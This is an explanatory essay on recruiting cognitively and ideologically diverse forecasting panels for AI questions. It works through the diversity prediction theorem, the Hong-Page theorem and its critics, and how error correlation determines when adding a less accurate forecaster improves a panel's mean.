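# Recruiting cognitively and ideologically diverse panels for AI forecasting

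## What a diverse forecasting panel is and what it should fix

A forecasting panel is a group of people or AI systems that forecast the same questions. An organiser collects their forecasts and usually combines them. Panels on artificial intelligence answer questions such as how high the best model will score on a test by a given date, or how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe this century. The Forecasting Research Institute has run one such panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), since 2025. Each month it surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and others. The fourth round, described in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, covered the use of AI in AI research, technology companies' valuations and hiring, and the construction of very large computing sites.

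A diverse panel is one whose members the organiser has deliberately chosen to differ in how they think and in their ideology. This is meant to prevent a shared bias, because if all the members lean the same way, the combined forecast does too, however many members there are. Mixing helps if it makes the forecast more accurate, but people often judge it by evidence that the members disagree, which is much easier to find.

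### Combining forecasts and scoring them

Suppose three panelists estimate the probability that an AI system will pass a certain engineering exam by the end of next year, and they answer 10, 50 and 60 percent. The panel's combined forecast is a single number, which can be either the mean, 40 percent, or the median, 50 percent. The spread is how far apart the forecasts are, measured by their variance. Here the answers are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 away from the mean, and the variance is the average of the squares of those distances, about 0.047.

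Evaluators usually grade a probability with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the system passes the exam, the panel's mean of 0.4 scores 0.36 and its median of 0.5 scores 0.25. If the system fails, the mean scores 0.16 and the median again scores 0.25. A forecaster who answers 50 percent to every question always scores 0.25, so that score is a useful baseline for knowing nothing. Because events with a 40 percent chance happen fairly often, a single question is weak evidence of accuracy, and evaluators average the scores over many questions.

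### What averaging removes and what it leaves

A forecaster's error has two parts. One is peculiar to the person: a misread chart, an odd anecdote, a bad morning. The other part is common to the panel, perhaps because everyone relied on the same chart and the chart was wrong. Take a panel that estimates the score, out of 100, that the best model will reach on a new test. Write each member's error as b + u, where b is the same for everybody and u differs from one member to the next, at random and independently, with a typical size of σ. The expected squared error of the average of n forecasts is then

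b² + σ²/n.

Suppose forecasters share an error, b, of 10 points, and their independent random errors have a standard deviation, σ, of 20 points. One forecaster then has an expected squared error of 500, which corresponds to a miss of about 22 points. Averaging 16 forecasts reduces it to 125, a miss of about 11 points, and averaging 1,000 reduces it to 100.4, a miss of about 10. Adding more forecasters barely helps after that, because the random errors have nearly averaged out and what remains is the 10-point error they share.

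The corresponding measure for a pair of forecasters is error correlation, which is how far the two tend to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions. If the common part of the error in the example keeps its typical size of 10 points but makes forecasts too high on some questions and too low on others, the correlation between any two members' errors is 100 divided by 500, or 0.2. Even a correlation this low makes nearly everyone after the first few dozen panelists redundant.

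Popular accounts of the wisdom of crowds tend to leave out b, the shared error. *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) criticizes purely statistical explanations for assuming that individual errors fall evenly on both sides of the truth. The paper's experiments found systematic errors in the collective estimate, and the size of those errors depended on how skilled the subjects were at the task. The paper also calls the celebrated accuracy of crowds an illusion that comes from paying attention only to the successes. One need not go that far, because averaging does remove random error, whether or not the panel is diverse, but shared error needs a different treatment.

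### Proposed remedies for AI forecasting

AI forecasters might share error for several reasons. They look at much the same public data on computing power and test scores, so a test whose questions have leaked into the models' training data could mislead them all. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models mostly drafted and the human authors checked, write that forecasting communities and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives. They also say that computer scientists dominate the field and that it relies on a handful of models that project progress from the growth of computing power. Shared methods can also lead to shared error. Nardo (2026), in a short forum post, *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the forecasters with the best records on AI earned them by taking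 technical trend lines seriously, and that this habit serves them worse on politics, the economy and culture. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over 18 months nearly everyone except the leaders of AI companies had expected too little progress, a pattern that a shared error would produce.

The most familiar remedy is to recruit more widely. Sarma and colleagues want to include econometricians, cognitive scientists, historians of technology and complex systems researchers, who could notice what computer scientists take for granted. A historian might bring up the electrification of American factories, where sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. An economist will ask who has to reorganise what before a capable model changes anyone's output. Other proposals add skeptics of machine learning,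 people of different politics, and experts from outside the West. (Some organisers also want this mix to give a voice to the people AI will affect, which is a separate aim.) Wider recruitment is meant to change the facts and models from which the panel's members reason.

An organiser can also ignore biographies and prefer candidates whose past forecasting errors have not correlated with those of the members already chosen. Two computer scientists from one department may complement each other better than an economist and a historian. This method measures error correlation directly, which is what matters, but it needs a stock of questions with known answers. Nobody has a track record on the arrival of human-level AI, because it is a single event. Sarma and colleagues propose frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, which would at least provide track records on related questions.

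The Delphi method changes how panel members learn from one another without changing who is on the panel. Members give estimates anonymously, the organiser shows them the group's results, and they estimate again, usually with reasons, for two or more rounds. This is meant to let members share what they know without the most senior or most talkative person dominating.

The last remedy is to appoint opponents. A red team attacks a forecast, and Sarma and colleagues propose that such teams construct scenarios in which the leading AI forecasts fail. In an adversarial collaboration, people who already disagree agree on questions or tests that could distinguish between their views. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one for eight weeks in April and May 2023, which it describes in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. It brought together 11 people who doubted that AI would cause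 an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were worried about it. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people picked for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The other two were domain experts, people picked for professional knowledge of the subject. The worried group were all domain experts suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, and by the wider effective altruism community. Appointing opponents is meant to make forecasters answer objections they would otherwise never hear. It does less to increase variety within each group, and 11 people recruited through one network could well share an error that their opponents don't make.

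### From different people to a better forecast

Social diversity means differences in who people are: nationality, gender, profession, politics. Cognitive diversity means differences in the information, models or methods they use to forecast. An organiser can read the first off a list of names and affiliations. Averaging can only make use of the second. An economist in Nairobi and a programmer in California who both extend the same trend line have, for the purposes of the combined forecast, one opinion between them. (Social diversity might still matter in a group that talks, if people check a stranger's claims more carefully than a colleague's, but then too it has to alter somebody's forecast.)

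Any remedy that works by mixing people therefore depends on two links. Different people must forecast differently, and their differences must cancel error.

Organisers mostly assume that diverse members will produce diverse forecasts. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) treats individual accuracy and predictive diversity as the two ingredients of an accurate crowd, and expects people of diverse experience and aptitude to supply the second. But it also notes that modern tools for finding information may make each person more accurate while making everyone's predictions more alike. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which a language model forecast economic variables in the role of many different personas. The gap between its higher and lower forecasts was mostly under 0.001 of a percentage point, against 0.17 points or more for human forecasters. Human panelists should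 not be expected to agree that closely, but a varied list of members does not guarantee varied forecasts.

Panellists also have to be answering the same question for their differences to be useful. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who sees no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because one is predicting when the technology will be invented and the other when it will affect jobs. Wording alone can produce similar gaps. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. If an organiser pooled answers to these two questions, the range would be wide but the average would be meaningless.

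As for the second link, a small change to the exam example shows what can go wrong. Start with a panel whose forecasts are 40, 50 and 60 percent, and let the AI system pass. The mean is 50 percent and its Brier score 0.25. Now replace one member in the hope of a livelier mix:

| Panel | Mean | Spread | Brier score if the system passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 50, 60 percent | 50 percent | 0.007 | 0.25 |
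| 10, 50, 60 percent | 40 percent | 0.047 | 0.36 |
| 40, 50, 90 percent | 60 percent | 0.047 | 0.16 |

Both replacements increase the spread by the same amount, about sevenfold, but the skeptical newcomer makes the forecast worse while the bullish one improves it. If the system had failed the exam, the reverse would be true. The diversity prediction theorem is an exact identity relating spread to the error of the mean, but an organiser can't use it to tell beforehand whether the panel's forecast is too high or too low.

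### The test of accuracy

Each of these remedies works if the panel's combined forecast is more accurate than that of a comparable, less diverse panel.

To be comparable, both panels should answer the same questions at the same time, with the same number of members and the same rule for combining forecasts. Suppose an organiser adds five historians to five computer scientists and the forecast improves. The improvement may come only from the panel's larger size. With the figures used earlier, a shared error of 10 points and a random error of 20, going from five members to ten lowers the expected squared error from 180 to 140 even if the historians share all of the computer scientists' common error. In that case, five more computer scientists would have helped just as much. The comparison should also account for members' individual skill, because newcomers who are better forecasters will improve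 a panel whether or not they make it more diverse.

Such comparisons are easier to arrange with panels of AI models than with panels of professors. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) mainly tested whether models forecast better after reading one another's forecasts, using 202 yes-or-no questions with known answers from a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus. They used both mixed panels (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and panels made up of a single model, and varied whether the members had the same information or different pieces of it. This design can distinguish gains due to different models from gains due to different information.

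A wider range of forecasts does not pass the test by itself, as the three small panels show, and results from real panels are consistent with this. In *Prompting for Policy*, the human forecasters disagreed with one another vastly more than the AI personas did. Yet the two panels had identical average errors in seven of 16 comparisons on the period covered by the model's training data, and in many of the others their errors differed by no more than a tenth of a percentage point. This is good evidence that a panel's accuracy can't be inferred from how much its members disagree. It doesn't settle whether mixing helps, because people and personas differ in far more than the spread of their forecasts.

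A wide range of forecasts can also describe uncertainty honestly. Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasts to the contingencies that defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on how probable they are. They cite LEAP's 2025 results, in which experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put it at about 81 percent or more, and another quarter at about 30 percent or less. (In October 2026 Todd wrote that AI seemed to have solved one the month before, though formal validation was still to come and could take several years.) Someone planning research budgets in 2025 was better off with both figures than with a single number from the middle. The personas' near-unanimity would be a poor guide to that kind of uncertainty, however small their average error, because no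 one knows next year's unemployment rate to a thousandth of a point. A range is honest if outcomes fall inside it about as often as the panel says they will, and stretching it by inviting a few eccentrics doesn't meet that standard either.

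## What the diversity prediction theorem proves

People who argue that disagreement improves a forecast often cite the diversity prediction theorem, which Scott Page of the University of Michigan made popular. In his lecture slides *Leveraging Diversity*, Page writes it as crowd error = average error − diversity. Crowd error is the squared error of the mean forecast, average error is the mean of the members' squared errors, and diversity is the spread of their forecasts. In the exam example, the same increase in spread made one panel better and another worse, so more spread does not always mean less error, although the minus sign can easily lead a reader to think it does.

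### Derivation

Let θ be the outcome, s₁ to sₙ the forecasts and c their mean. Each member's error splits into the member's distance from the mean and the mean's distance from the outcome:

sᵢ − θ = (sᵢ − c) + (c − θ).

Square both sides and average over the panel. The cross term, 2(sᵢ − c)(c − θ), averages to zero because distances above and below a mean always cancel. What remains is

average of (sᵢ − θ)² = spread + (c − θ)²,

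and moving the spread to the other side gives the theorem. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, points out that this is a version of Pythagoras' theorem.

The derivation works for any numbers, whether or not they are forecasts. The two sides of the equation would still be equal if the predictions of next year's unemployment rate were three neighbours' house numbers, so no data could confirm or refute the theorem. The abstract of *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* reports experimental results "in disagreement with" the theorem, but the paper acknowledges that it disputes an interpretation of the theorem, not the theorem itself.

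Spread is never negative, so the theorem guarantees that the squared error of the mean is never larger than the average squared error of the members. If squared error is what counts, an organiser who can't tell good forecasters from bad ones should therefore prefer the mean to a member picked at random. This is weaker than the claim that the mean beats most members. *Wisdom of crowds* (Reia and Fontanari, 2020) describes a forecast of American economic output in which about 85 percent of the 39 economists came closer than their average. Four of the 39 were wildly off, which raised the average individual squared error above that of the mean.

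### Why more spread can mean more error

Suppose three panelists forecast the score, out of 100, that the best AI model will reach on a new test. They say 30, 35 and 40, and the model scores 90. The table shows this panel and two others, each with a replacement for the panelist who said 30.

| Forecasts | Mean | Average squared error of members | Spread | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
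| 30, 35, 40 | 35 | 3,042 | 16.7 | 3,025 |
| 10, 35, 40 | 28.3 | 3,975 | 172 | 3,803 |
| 80, 35, 40 | 51.7 | 1,875 | 406 | 1,469 |

Bringing in the member who says 10 multiplies the spread by ten but makes the mean worse. The newcomer is less accurate than the person replaced, which adds 933 to the average individual error, while the spread grows by only 156. Bringing in the member who says 80 instead raises the spread by 389 and lowers the average individual error by 1,167, so three quarters of the improvement comes from having a better forecaster. Changing one member changes both terms, so reading the equation as "raise the spread and the error falls" wrongly assumes that the average individual error stays the same.

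Once the outcome is known, the equation can still be used to split the average individual error into spread, which averaging removes, and error that the panel shares. In 1907 Francis Galton analysed visitors' guesses of an ox's weight at an English livestock fair. Page's slides give these guesses an average squared error of 2,956.0 and a spread of 2,955.4, which leaves a crowd error of 0.6. A typical guess was about 54 pounds out, while the mean was less than one pound out, so averaging removed nearly all of the error. In the panel that said 30, 35 and 40, spread accounts for only about half of one percent of the average individual error, and the rest is shared.

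The guarantee that the mean beats the average member also depends on squaring. If the penalty is the distance from the outcome and all the members miss on the same side, as in the table, the mean's penalty equals the members' average penalty. If the penalty is the square root of the distance, averaging makes things worse. For the panel of 80, 35 and 40, the members' average penalty is 5.9, while the mean's is 6.2. Forecasters graded this way could still benefit from hearing one another's reasons, because talking may give them information they lacked, which the formula doesn't account for. The Brier score does square the error, so the theorem applies to it, but part of the benefit attributed to disagreement comes from the choice of score.

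### When one newcomer helps

How far off can a newcomer be and still improve the mean? Suppose n forecasters are too high by m on average, and a newcomer misses by e, counted as positive when too high and negative when too low. The enlarged panel's mean then misses by (nm + e)/(n + 1). It improves on the old mean when this lies between −m and m, which works out to

−(2n + 1)m < e < m.

Suppose ten people's forecasts of a model's test score average 70, and the model scores 60. Then m is 10, and a newcomer helps with any error between −210 and 10, which on a scale from 0 to 100 means any forecast below 70. Even a skeptic who forecasts 5, missing by 55 points, pulls the mean to 64.1 and cuts its error from 10 points to about 4. But if the model scores 75, the panel's mean was 5 points too low, and only a forecast above 70 can help. The same skeptic then more than doubles the error, to about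 11 points.

The lower limit starts to matter when the panel is already accurate. If the ten forecasters had averaged 61 and the model scored 60, a newcomer's forecast would have to be between 39 and 61 to improve the mean. Adding the skeptic's forecast of 5 would increase the panel's error from one point to about four.

A skeptic helps a panel that errs high, within wide limits, and harms one that errs low. The rule does not depend on spread. On the questions that Todd scored, most panels needed somebody more bullish. An organiser who knew in advance which way the panel leaned could adjust the mean instead of adding a newcomer. Without that knowledge, the organiser has to judge the newcomer's value across many questions, where it depends on how the newcomer's errors covary with the panel's.

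### Ability and diversity are not symmetrical

Romaniega shows that raising ability is a more reliable way to make a panel accurate than raising diversity, even though average error and spread enter the equation with equal weight. The error of the mean can't exceed the average individual error, so bringing the average individual error towards zero also brings the error of the mean towards zero, whatever happens to the spread. Increasing the spread doesn't guarantee a more accurate mean. The spread can never exceed the average individual error, so a panel with a very large spread must also have members who are, on average, very wrong. In Romaniega's example, with two forecasts and a true value of one half, the spread rises from 0.04 to 0.14 and the squared error of the mean rises more than fortyfold, from 0.0025 to 0.1056.

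He overstates the point when he writes that the maximum possible error cannot fall if diversity increases. The panel that gains a member who says 80 is a counterexample, because its diversity rises from 16.7 to 406 while its maximum possible error falls from 3,042 to 1,875. It is still true that enough ability guarantees accuracy and that no amount of diversity does.

Romaniega also corrects Page's claim in a lecture that a crowd can go badly wrong only if its members are wrong on average and also alike. A crowd whose members' predictions vary widely can also be badly wrong, provided that their average individual error is even larger than the crowd's. Romaniega acknowledges that Page gets this right elsewhere. In his book *The Diversity Bonus*, Page warns that picking the three most diverse people makes even less sense than picking the three most accurate.

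### The Hong-Page theorem on problem solving

The diversity prediction theorem is often presented alongside a different theorem, known by the slogan "diversity trumps ability", which concerns the search for a solution. Hong and Page presented that theorem in a 2004 paper, *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*.

In this example, the problem is to find the single most efficient engine in a set of possible designs. A problem solver is a fixed search rule that starts from a given design, tries certain changes, keeps any that help, and stops when none do. Its ability is the average efficiency of the designs where it stops, across all starting designs. A group can work as a relay, with each member starting from the design where the previous one stopped, until no member can improve it.

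Hong and Page assume that no solver makes a design worse and that no solver always finds the best one. They also assume that whenever one solver gets stuck short of the best design, another can improve it, and that exactly one solver has the highest ability. They draw solvers at random from the pool, with repeats allowed. With probability one, there are group sizes N₁ and N, with N₁ smaller than N, for which N₁ randomly drawn solvers outperform the N₁ most able of N drawn solvers.

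The proof makes both the group size, N₁, and the pool of candidates large. A large enough random group will have so many different search rules that at least one member can improve on any design short of the best. If the pool is much larger than the group, its N₁ ablest members will all be copies of the single best solver, who by assumption sometimes gets stuck.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation. They placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had three step lengths between 1 and 12, tried them in turn, and moved whenever a step led to a higher value. Over 50 trials, teams of the ten best solvers reached an average value of 92.56, and teams of ten random solvers reached 94.53. When steps could be as long as 20, the averages were 93.52 and 96.08, respectively. The best solvers tended to use the same steps and so got stuck in the same places.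 The solvers also differed little in ability. In one typical run with the shorter steps, the best individual solver scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3.

### Objections and replies

Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, argues that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. It fails when two designs have the same value, because solvers can move back and forth between them without improving anything, which still satisfies the assumption that somebody always moves on. Requiring all values to differ repairs this, but the assumptions then already imply that the full pool always finds the best design and that the top solver alone doesn't. Thompson illustrates the rest with a die whose six faces represent six solvers. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six, whereas the best fifty out of 10,000 throws will almost certainly be fifty copies of the same solver.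 Copies add nothing in this model, since each gets stuck where the others do. The theorem therefore compares a whole team with one of its members, so an employer choosing among real applicants, who aren't copies of one another, learns nothing from it.

Hong and Page had anticipated part of this, writing that the identical copies are a by-product of the simplified, finite version of the theorem and that the best solvers in the general version are merely similar. Romaniega answers that copies occur in the general version too, and that the similarity of the best solvers is built into its assumptions. To show how much the result depends on those assumptions, he proves a theorem with the opposite conclusion. His version assumes that one member of the varied group makes a particular design worse, and that a disagreement between two members ends the search. The varied group then sometimes fails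 to find the best design, while a less varied group whose members never make a design worse always finds it. He doesn't claim that this result has social relevance, only that it is as defensible as the original.

Thompson also criticized the simulation. Its set-up generally breaks the theorem's assumptions, so the simulation and the theorem don't support each other. When Thompson assembled teams of ten with the greatest possible diversity by Hong and Page's measure, those teams did worse than the median of 200 random teams. Thompson concluded that the simulation illustrates the benefits of randomness.

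Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) review the replies in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. Page and the economist Daniel Kuehn argue that a tie-breaking rule resolves the counterexample. (Romaniega objects that such a rule would choose between two mediocre designs but never lead to the best one.) In response to the claim about randomness, Grim, Singer and colleagues point out that some diverse teams regularly beat random ones. They also repeated the simulation on 1,000 random landscapes with teams of nine, and the random team won 97.6 percent of the time.

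Grim and colleagues add a criticism that matters more for choosing forecasters, which is that the best solvers on a random landscape are merely lucky, whereas an expert should also do well on the next problem of the same kind. In one of their runs, step lengths 4 and 12 appeared in all nine of the best solvers, but in the next two runs neither appeared in any. When they smoothed the landscape, so that neighbouring points had similar values and skill carried over from one problem to another, teams of experts typically outperformed more diverse ones. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, concludes more generally that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when. Barrett (2025) still defends the theorem, which the political theorist Hélène Landemore prominently applied to democracy. In *What Can We Learn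 from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, he argues that critics have been too quick to dismiss it as irrelevant to real democracies.

For a forecasting panel, the dispute matters less than one feature of the model that both sides accept. The solvers can see at once whether a change is an improvement, so they discard useless suggestions and keep the better design. Panelists forecasting next year's AI capabilities can't check a proposed number against the outcome, and the mean includes bad forecasts along with good ones. The assumption that no member ever makes things worse fails whenever a panelist moves the mean away from the outcome. The theorem more closely fits tasks in which members can check one another's contributions, such as finding a bug in a forecasting model or a missing step in a scenario.

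Researchers who compare kinds of task separate them for similar reasons. Duijf, in *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems*, distinguishes search, prediction and yes-or-no classification, and builds a new model for classification because results about the other two don't settle it. The introduction to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* cites earlier work in which diversity mattered more than ability for estimating quantities, while ability tended to matter more for hard technical problems. If that is right, the case for diversity is stronger in estimation, and it shouldn't rest on the theorem about problem solving.

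Page's example from prediction is the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how users would rate films. One team's best single model improved on Netflix's own system by 6.8 percent, and a combination of its 107 models improved on it by 8.4 percent. The combination therefore beat the team's best model, whereas the diversity prediction theorem guarantees only that it would beat the average one. But the contestants could train and test their models on half a million users' ratings, and a panel asked when AI will transform the economy has no comparable data.

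### Does spread track accuracy?

The theorem does not show whether crowds that disagree more tend to be more accurate in practice. *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* tested this with students at the University of São Paulo. In one experiment, 105 students guessed the number of candies in a jar. In two others, 139 students guessed the length of a paper strip and the number of pages in a book.

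| Object | True value | Mean guess | Share of individual guesses that the mean beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candies in a jar | 636 | 531 | 70 percent |
| Paper strip | 22.4 cm | 22.0 cm | 85 percent |
| Pages in a book | 784 | 561 | 63 percent |

One crowd provides only one spread and one error, so the experimenters made artificial crowds by drawing 10, 20, 40 or 60 guesses at random from the full set, 10,000 times for each size. If crowds with more spread were more accurate, the correlation between spread and the crowd's error would be strongly negative. For the candies, the correlation ranged from −0.005 to 0.07. For the strip, it fell from 0.28 in crowds of 10 to −0.11 in crowds of 60.

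This is weaker evidence against diversity than it looks. Reia and Fontanari note that crowds drawn from the same set of guesses are not independent of one another. The spread of guesses also varied between crowds only by chance, since no one had recruited different kinds of people. When guesses follow a bell curve, as those for the strip roughly did, the mean and spread of a random sample are independent. A correlation near zero is therefore roughly what we should expect whether or not deliberately recruiting a mix of people works.

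The candy jar clearly shows how shared error affects a large crowd. The full group's estimate was 16.5 percent too low. A random crowd of five had a 14 percent chance of landing within 5 percent of the truth, the best of any size, and crowds of 20 or more did worse than a single guess picked at random. Small crowds sometimes avoided the common underestimate by luck, but this became less likely as crowds grew and their estimates converged on it.

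Reia and Fontanari avoided the problem of overlapping crowds by using the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia collects economists' predictions every quarter. They examined forecasts of American gross domestic product, unadjusted for inflation, from 1968 to 2019. A typical round had about 37 economists. The correlation between spread and crowd error was 0.31 for forecasts of the current quarter, 0.25 for two quarters ahead and 0.14 for four quarters ahead.

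So wide disagreement among these economists was, if anything, a mild warning that their average would miss. The disagreement didn't necessarily cause the misses, since a quarter that is hard to predict can both spread out the forecasts and make their average less accurate. When Reia and Fontanari replaced the economists with simulated forecasters who had the same spread but no systematic error, the correlations were higher, between 0.37 and 0.44. Even an unbiased crowd misses by more when its members disagree more. The survey is therefore evidence against treating a wide spread as a sign that the average is trustworthy. It can't show whether a differently recruited panel would have forecast the same quarter better, because it compares one quarter with another.

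Across 8,650 sets of forecasts, covering ten economic indicators, the average forecast beat every individual economist in 1.7 percent of cases and beat most of them in 66.8 percent. For the simulated unbiased forecasters, the figures were 16.3 and 99.8 percent. In 85 percent of the sets, the economists' average missed by more than chance would plausibly allow if their errors had been independent and centred on the truth. This is strong evidence that professionals share errors, though not all of these need come from shared assumptions. An unexpected oil embargo or banking crisis pushes every forecast off in the same direction, whatever the forecaster's training, and a more varied panel corrects for the error only if some of its members anticipated the event.

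## When a less accurate forecaster improves a panel

Organisers seldom know whether a panel's next forecast will be too high or too low, but they may know what errors its members tend to make. A forecaster's bias is the average error over many questions, with errors counted as positive when the forecast is too high and negative when it is too low. The variance is the average squared difference between the errors and that bias. The covariance of two forecasters' errors is the average product of their differences on the same questions, and dividing it by both forecasters' standard deviations gives their error correlation.

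### The floor under a panel's error

The error of the mean is the members' average bias plus the average of their distances from it. Squaring that second average produces n² products. In n of them a member's distance multiplies itself, which gives a variance. In the other n(n − 1) it multiplies somebody else's, which gives a covariance. Dividing by n² and adding the bias gives

expected squared error of the mean = (average bias)² + (average variance)/n + ((n − 1)/n) × (average covariance).

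*When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) gives a more general version that allows unequal weights. As n grows, the variance term shrinks towards zero, leaving the squared bias and the average covariance, which adding more members of the same kind cannot reduce.

Suppose twenty unbiased type A forecasters predict test scores. Each has an error variance of 100, so a typical miss is 10 points, and the errors of any two have a covariance of 60. Their mean forecast has an expected squared error of 100/20 + (19/20) × 60 = 62, a typical miss of 7.9 points. With a thousand such forecasters, the expected squared error would be 60.04, a typical miss of 7.7 points.

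Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, expressed this limit as a number of people. If n equally accurate, unbiased experts all have the same error correlation ρ with one another, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. The type A forecasters have a correlation of 60/100, or 0.6, so twenty of them are worth 20/12.4, about 1.6. However many the organiser recruits, the number can't exceed 1/ρ.

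| Experts on the panel | Worth at correlation 0.2 | Worth at correlation 0.6 | Worth at correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, call it surprising how little another correlated expert usually adds.

Published correlations between experts' estimates don't measure how far the experts share errors. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009), which models why experts' estimates resemble one another, cites an earlier study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual page sales. Their estimates had an average correlation of 0.60. In economic modelling, the figures run from 0.82 to 0.96. Two perfect forecasters would give identical estimates and have no errors to share, so the correlation of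 0.60 at *Time* doesn't mean that the thirteen were worth only 1.6 independent forecasters.

### Ten worse forecasters

Now suppose the organiser replaces ten of the type A forecasters with ten of type B, who are unbiased but less accurate. Type B forecasters' errors have a variance of 150 and a covariance of 90 with one another. A panel of twenty type B forecasters would have an expected squared error of 93, which is 50% higher than that of twenty type A forecasters.

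The expected squared error is 10 + 54 = 64 for the average of ten type A forecasts and 15 + 81 = 96 for the average of ten type B forecasts. The panel's mean lies halfway between these two averages, so its expected squared error is 64/4 + 96/4 = 40, plus half the covariance between the errors of a type A and a type B forecaster.

| Panel | Covariance between types | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
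| 20 A | none | 62 |
| 10 A, 10 B | 20 | 50 |
| 10 A, 10 B | 44 | 62 |
| 10 A, 10 B | 50 | 65 |
| 16 A, 4 B | 50 | 60.2 |

The mixed panel is more accurate than the other panel if the covariance between types is below the break-even point of 44, which is an error correlation of about 0.36 between a type A and a type B forecaster. At a covariance of 20, the mixed panel is clearly more accurate even though half its members are worse forecasters, and at 50 it is less accurate.

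In the last row, where the covariance is 50, an even split with ten type B forecasters does worse than a panel made up entirely of type A, but a panel with only four type B forecasters does better. An organiser who gives up on mixing because an even split did worse may therefore be making a mistake.

The review *Forecasting* (2020) quotes Mannes and colleagues' view that averaging still helps when people differ greatly in accuracy, while another review, *Forecast combinations* (2022), warns that including inaccurate methods makes a combination worse. Both can be right, because the effect of adding a weak forecaster depends on how their errors covary with those of the others.

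For a single newcomer the condition is simple to state. Let Q be the present panel's expected squared error and q the newcomer's, and let r be the average product of the newcomer's error and the error of the panel's mean. Adding the newcomer to n members improves the mean if

q + 2nr < (2n + 1)Q.

With twenty type A forecasters, Q is 62 and the right-hand side is 2,542. An unbiased newcomer whose covariance with each of them is 50 improves the panel if q is below 542, which means a typical miss of up to 23 points, compared with 10 for the existing members. If the covariance is only 20, the newcomer's typical miss can be nearly 42 points. The improvement falls to zero at that limit, and the organiser should still prefer someone who is both different and accurate. But a panel can benefit from a much less accurate forecaster because the inequality multiplies the covariance by 40 and q by only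 one.

Hogarth reached a similar result in 1978 with a model that Broomell and Budescu restate. In his model, adding experts who lower the group's average correlation improves the mean more than adding those with the best individual records. Ashton's 1986 test supported the model's main predictions.

### Small panels and large ones

How much a panel should favour accurate members over unusual ones depends on its size. In *Optimal Forecasting Groups*, Lamberson and Page (2012) derive the best mix of forecasters who fall into types. They assume "type coherence": forecasters of the same type have the same expected accuracy, and their errors covary more than those of forecasters of different types. They find that the most accurate type should be in the majority in small groups, but that in large groups the type whose members' errors covary least with each other should dominate, even if it is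 less accurate.

In the example above, type A is better on both counts and should always be in the majority. The switch appears when type A is paired with a type C that has an error variance of 200 but a covariance of only 40 among its members, with a covariance of 20 between the two types.

| Panel size | Best mix | Error of best mix | Error if all A | Error if all C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 A, 1 C | 66.7 | 73.3 | 93.3 |
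| 6 | 3 A, 3 C | 51.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 30 | 11 A, 19 C | 37.3 | 61.3 | 45.3 |

In the formula for the error of a panel's mean forecast, individual variance counts for less as the panel grows. On a panel of three it has a weight of one third, so erratic members add substantially to the error. On a panel of thirty its weight is one thirtieth, and nearly all the remaining error comes from covariance. A company that consults three advisers about AI should therefore mostly look for good advisers, while a survey of several hundred people can include many erratic members, provided they don't all err in the same direction.

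### Biased forecasters

If type A and type B forecasters both overestimate by 10 points on average, the squared bias adds 100 to every panel's expected squared error. The all-A panel's error rises from 62 to 162, and the error of the mixed panel with a covariance of 20 between types rises from 50 to 150. Mixing still lowers the error by 12, but it doesn't reduce the 100 that comes from the shared bias. If type B instead underestimated by 10 points on average, the biases would cancel and the mixed panel's error would stay at 50.

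A badly biased newcomer can therefore improve a panel more than an unbiased one. The twenty type A forecasters, who are 10 points too high on average, have an expected squared error of 162 as a panel. Adding someone who resembles them in every way except for having no bias lowers it to 152.6. Adding someone who is 20 points too low on average, with a variance of 150 and the same covariance of 60, lowers it to 135.5, even though this person's own expected squared error is 550, against 100 for the unbiased newcomer.

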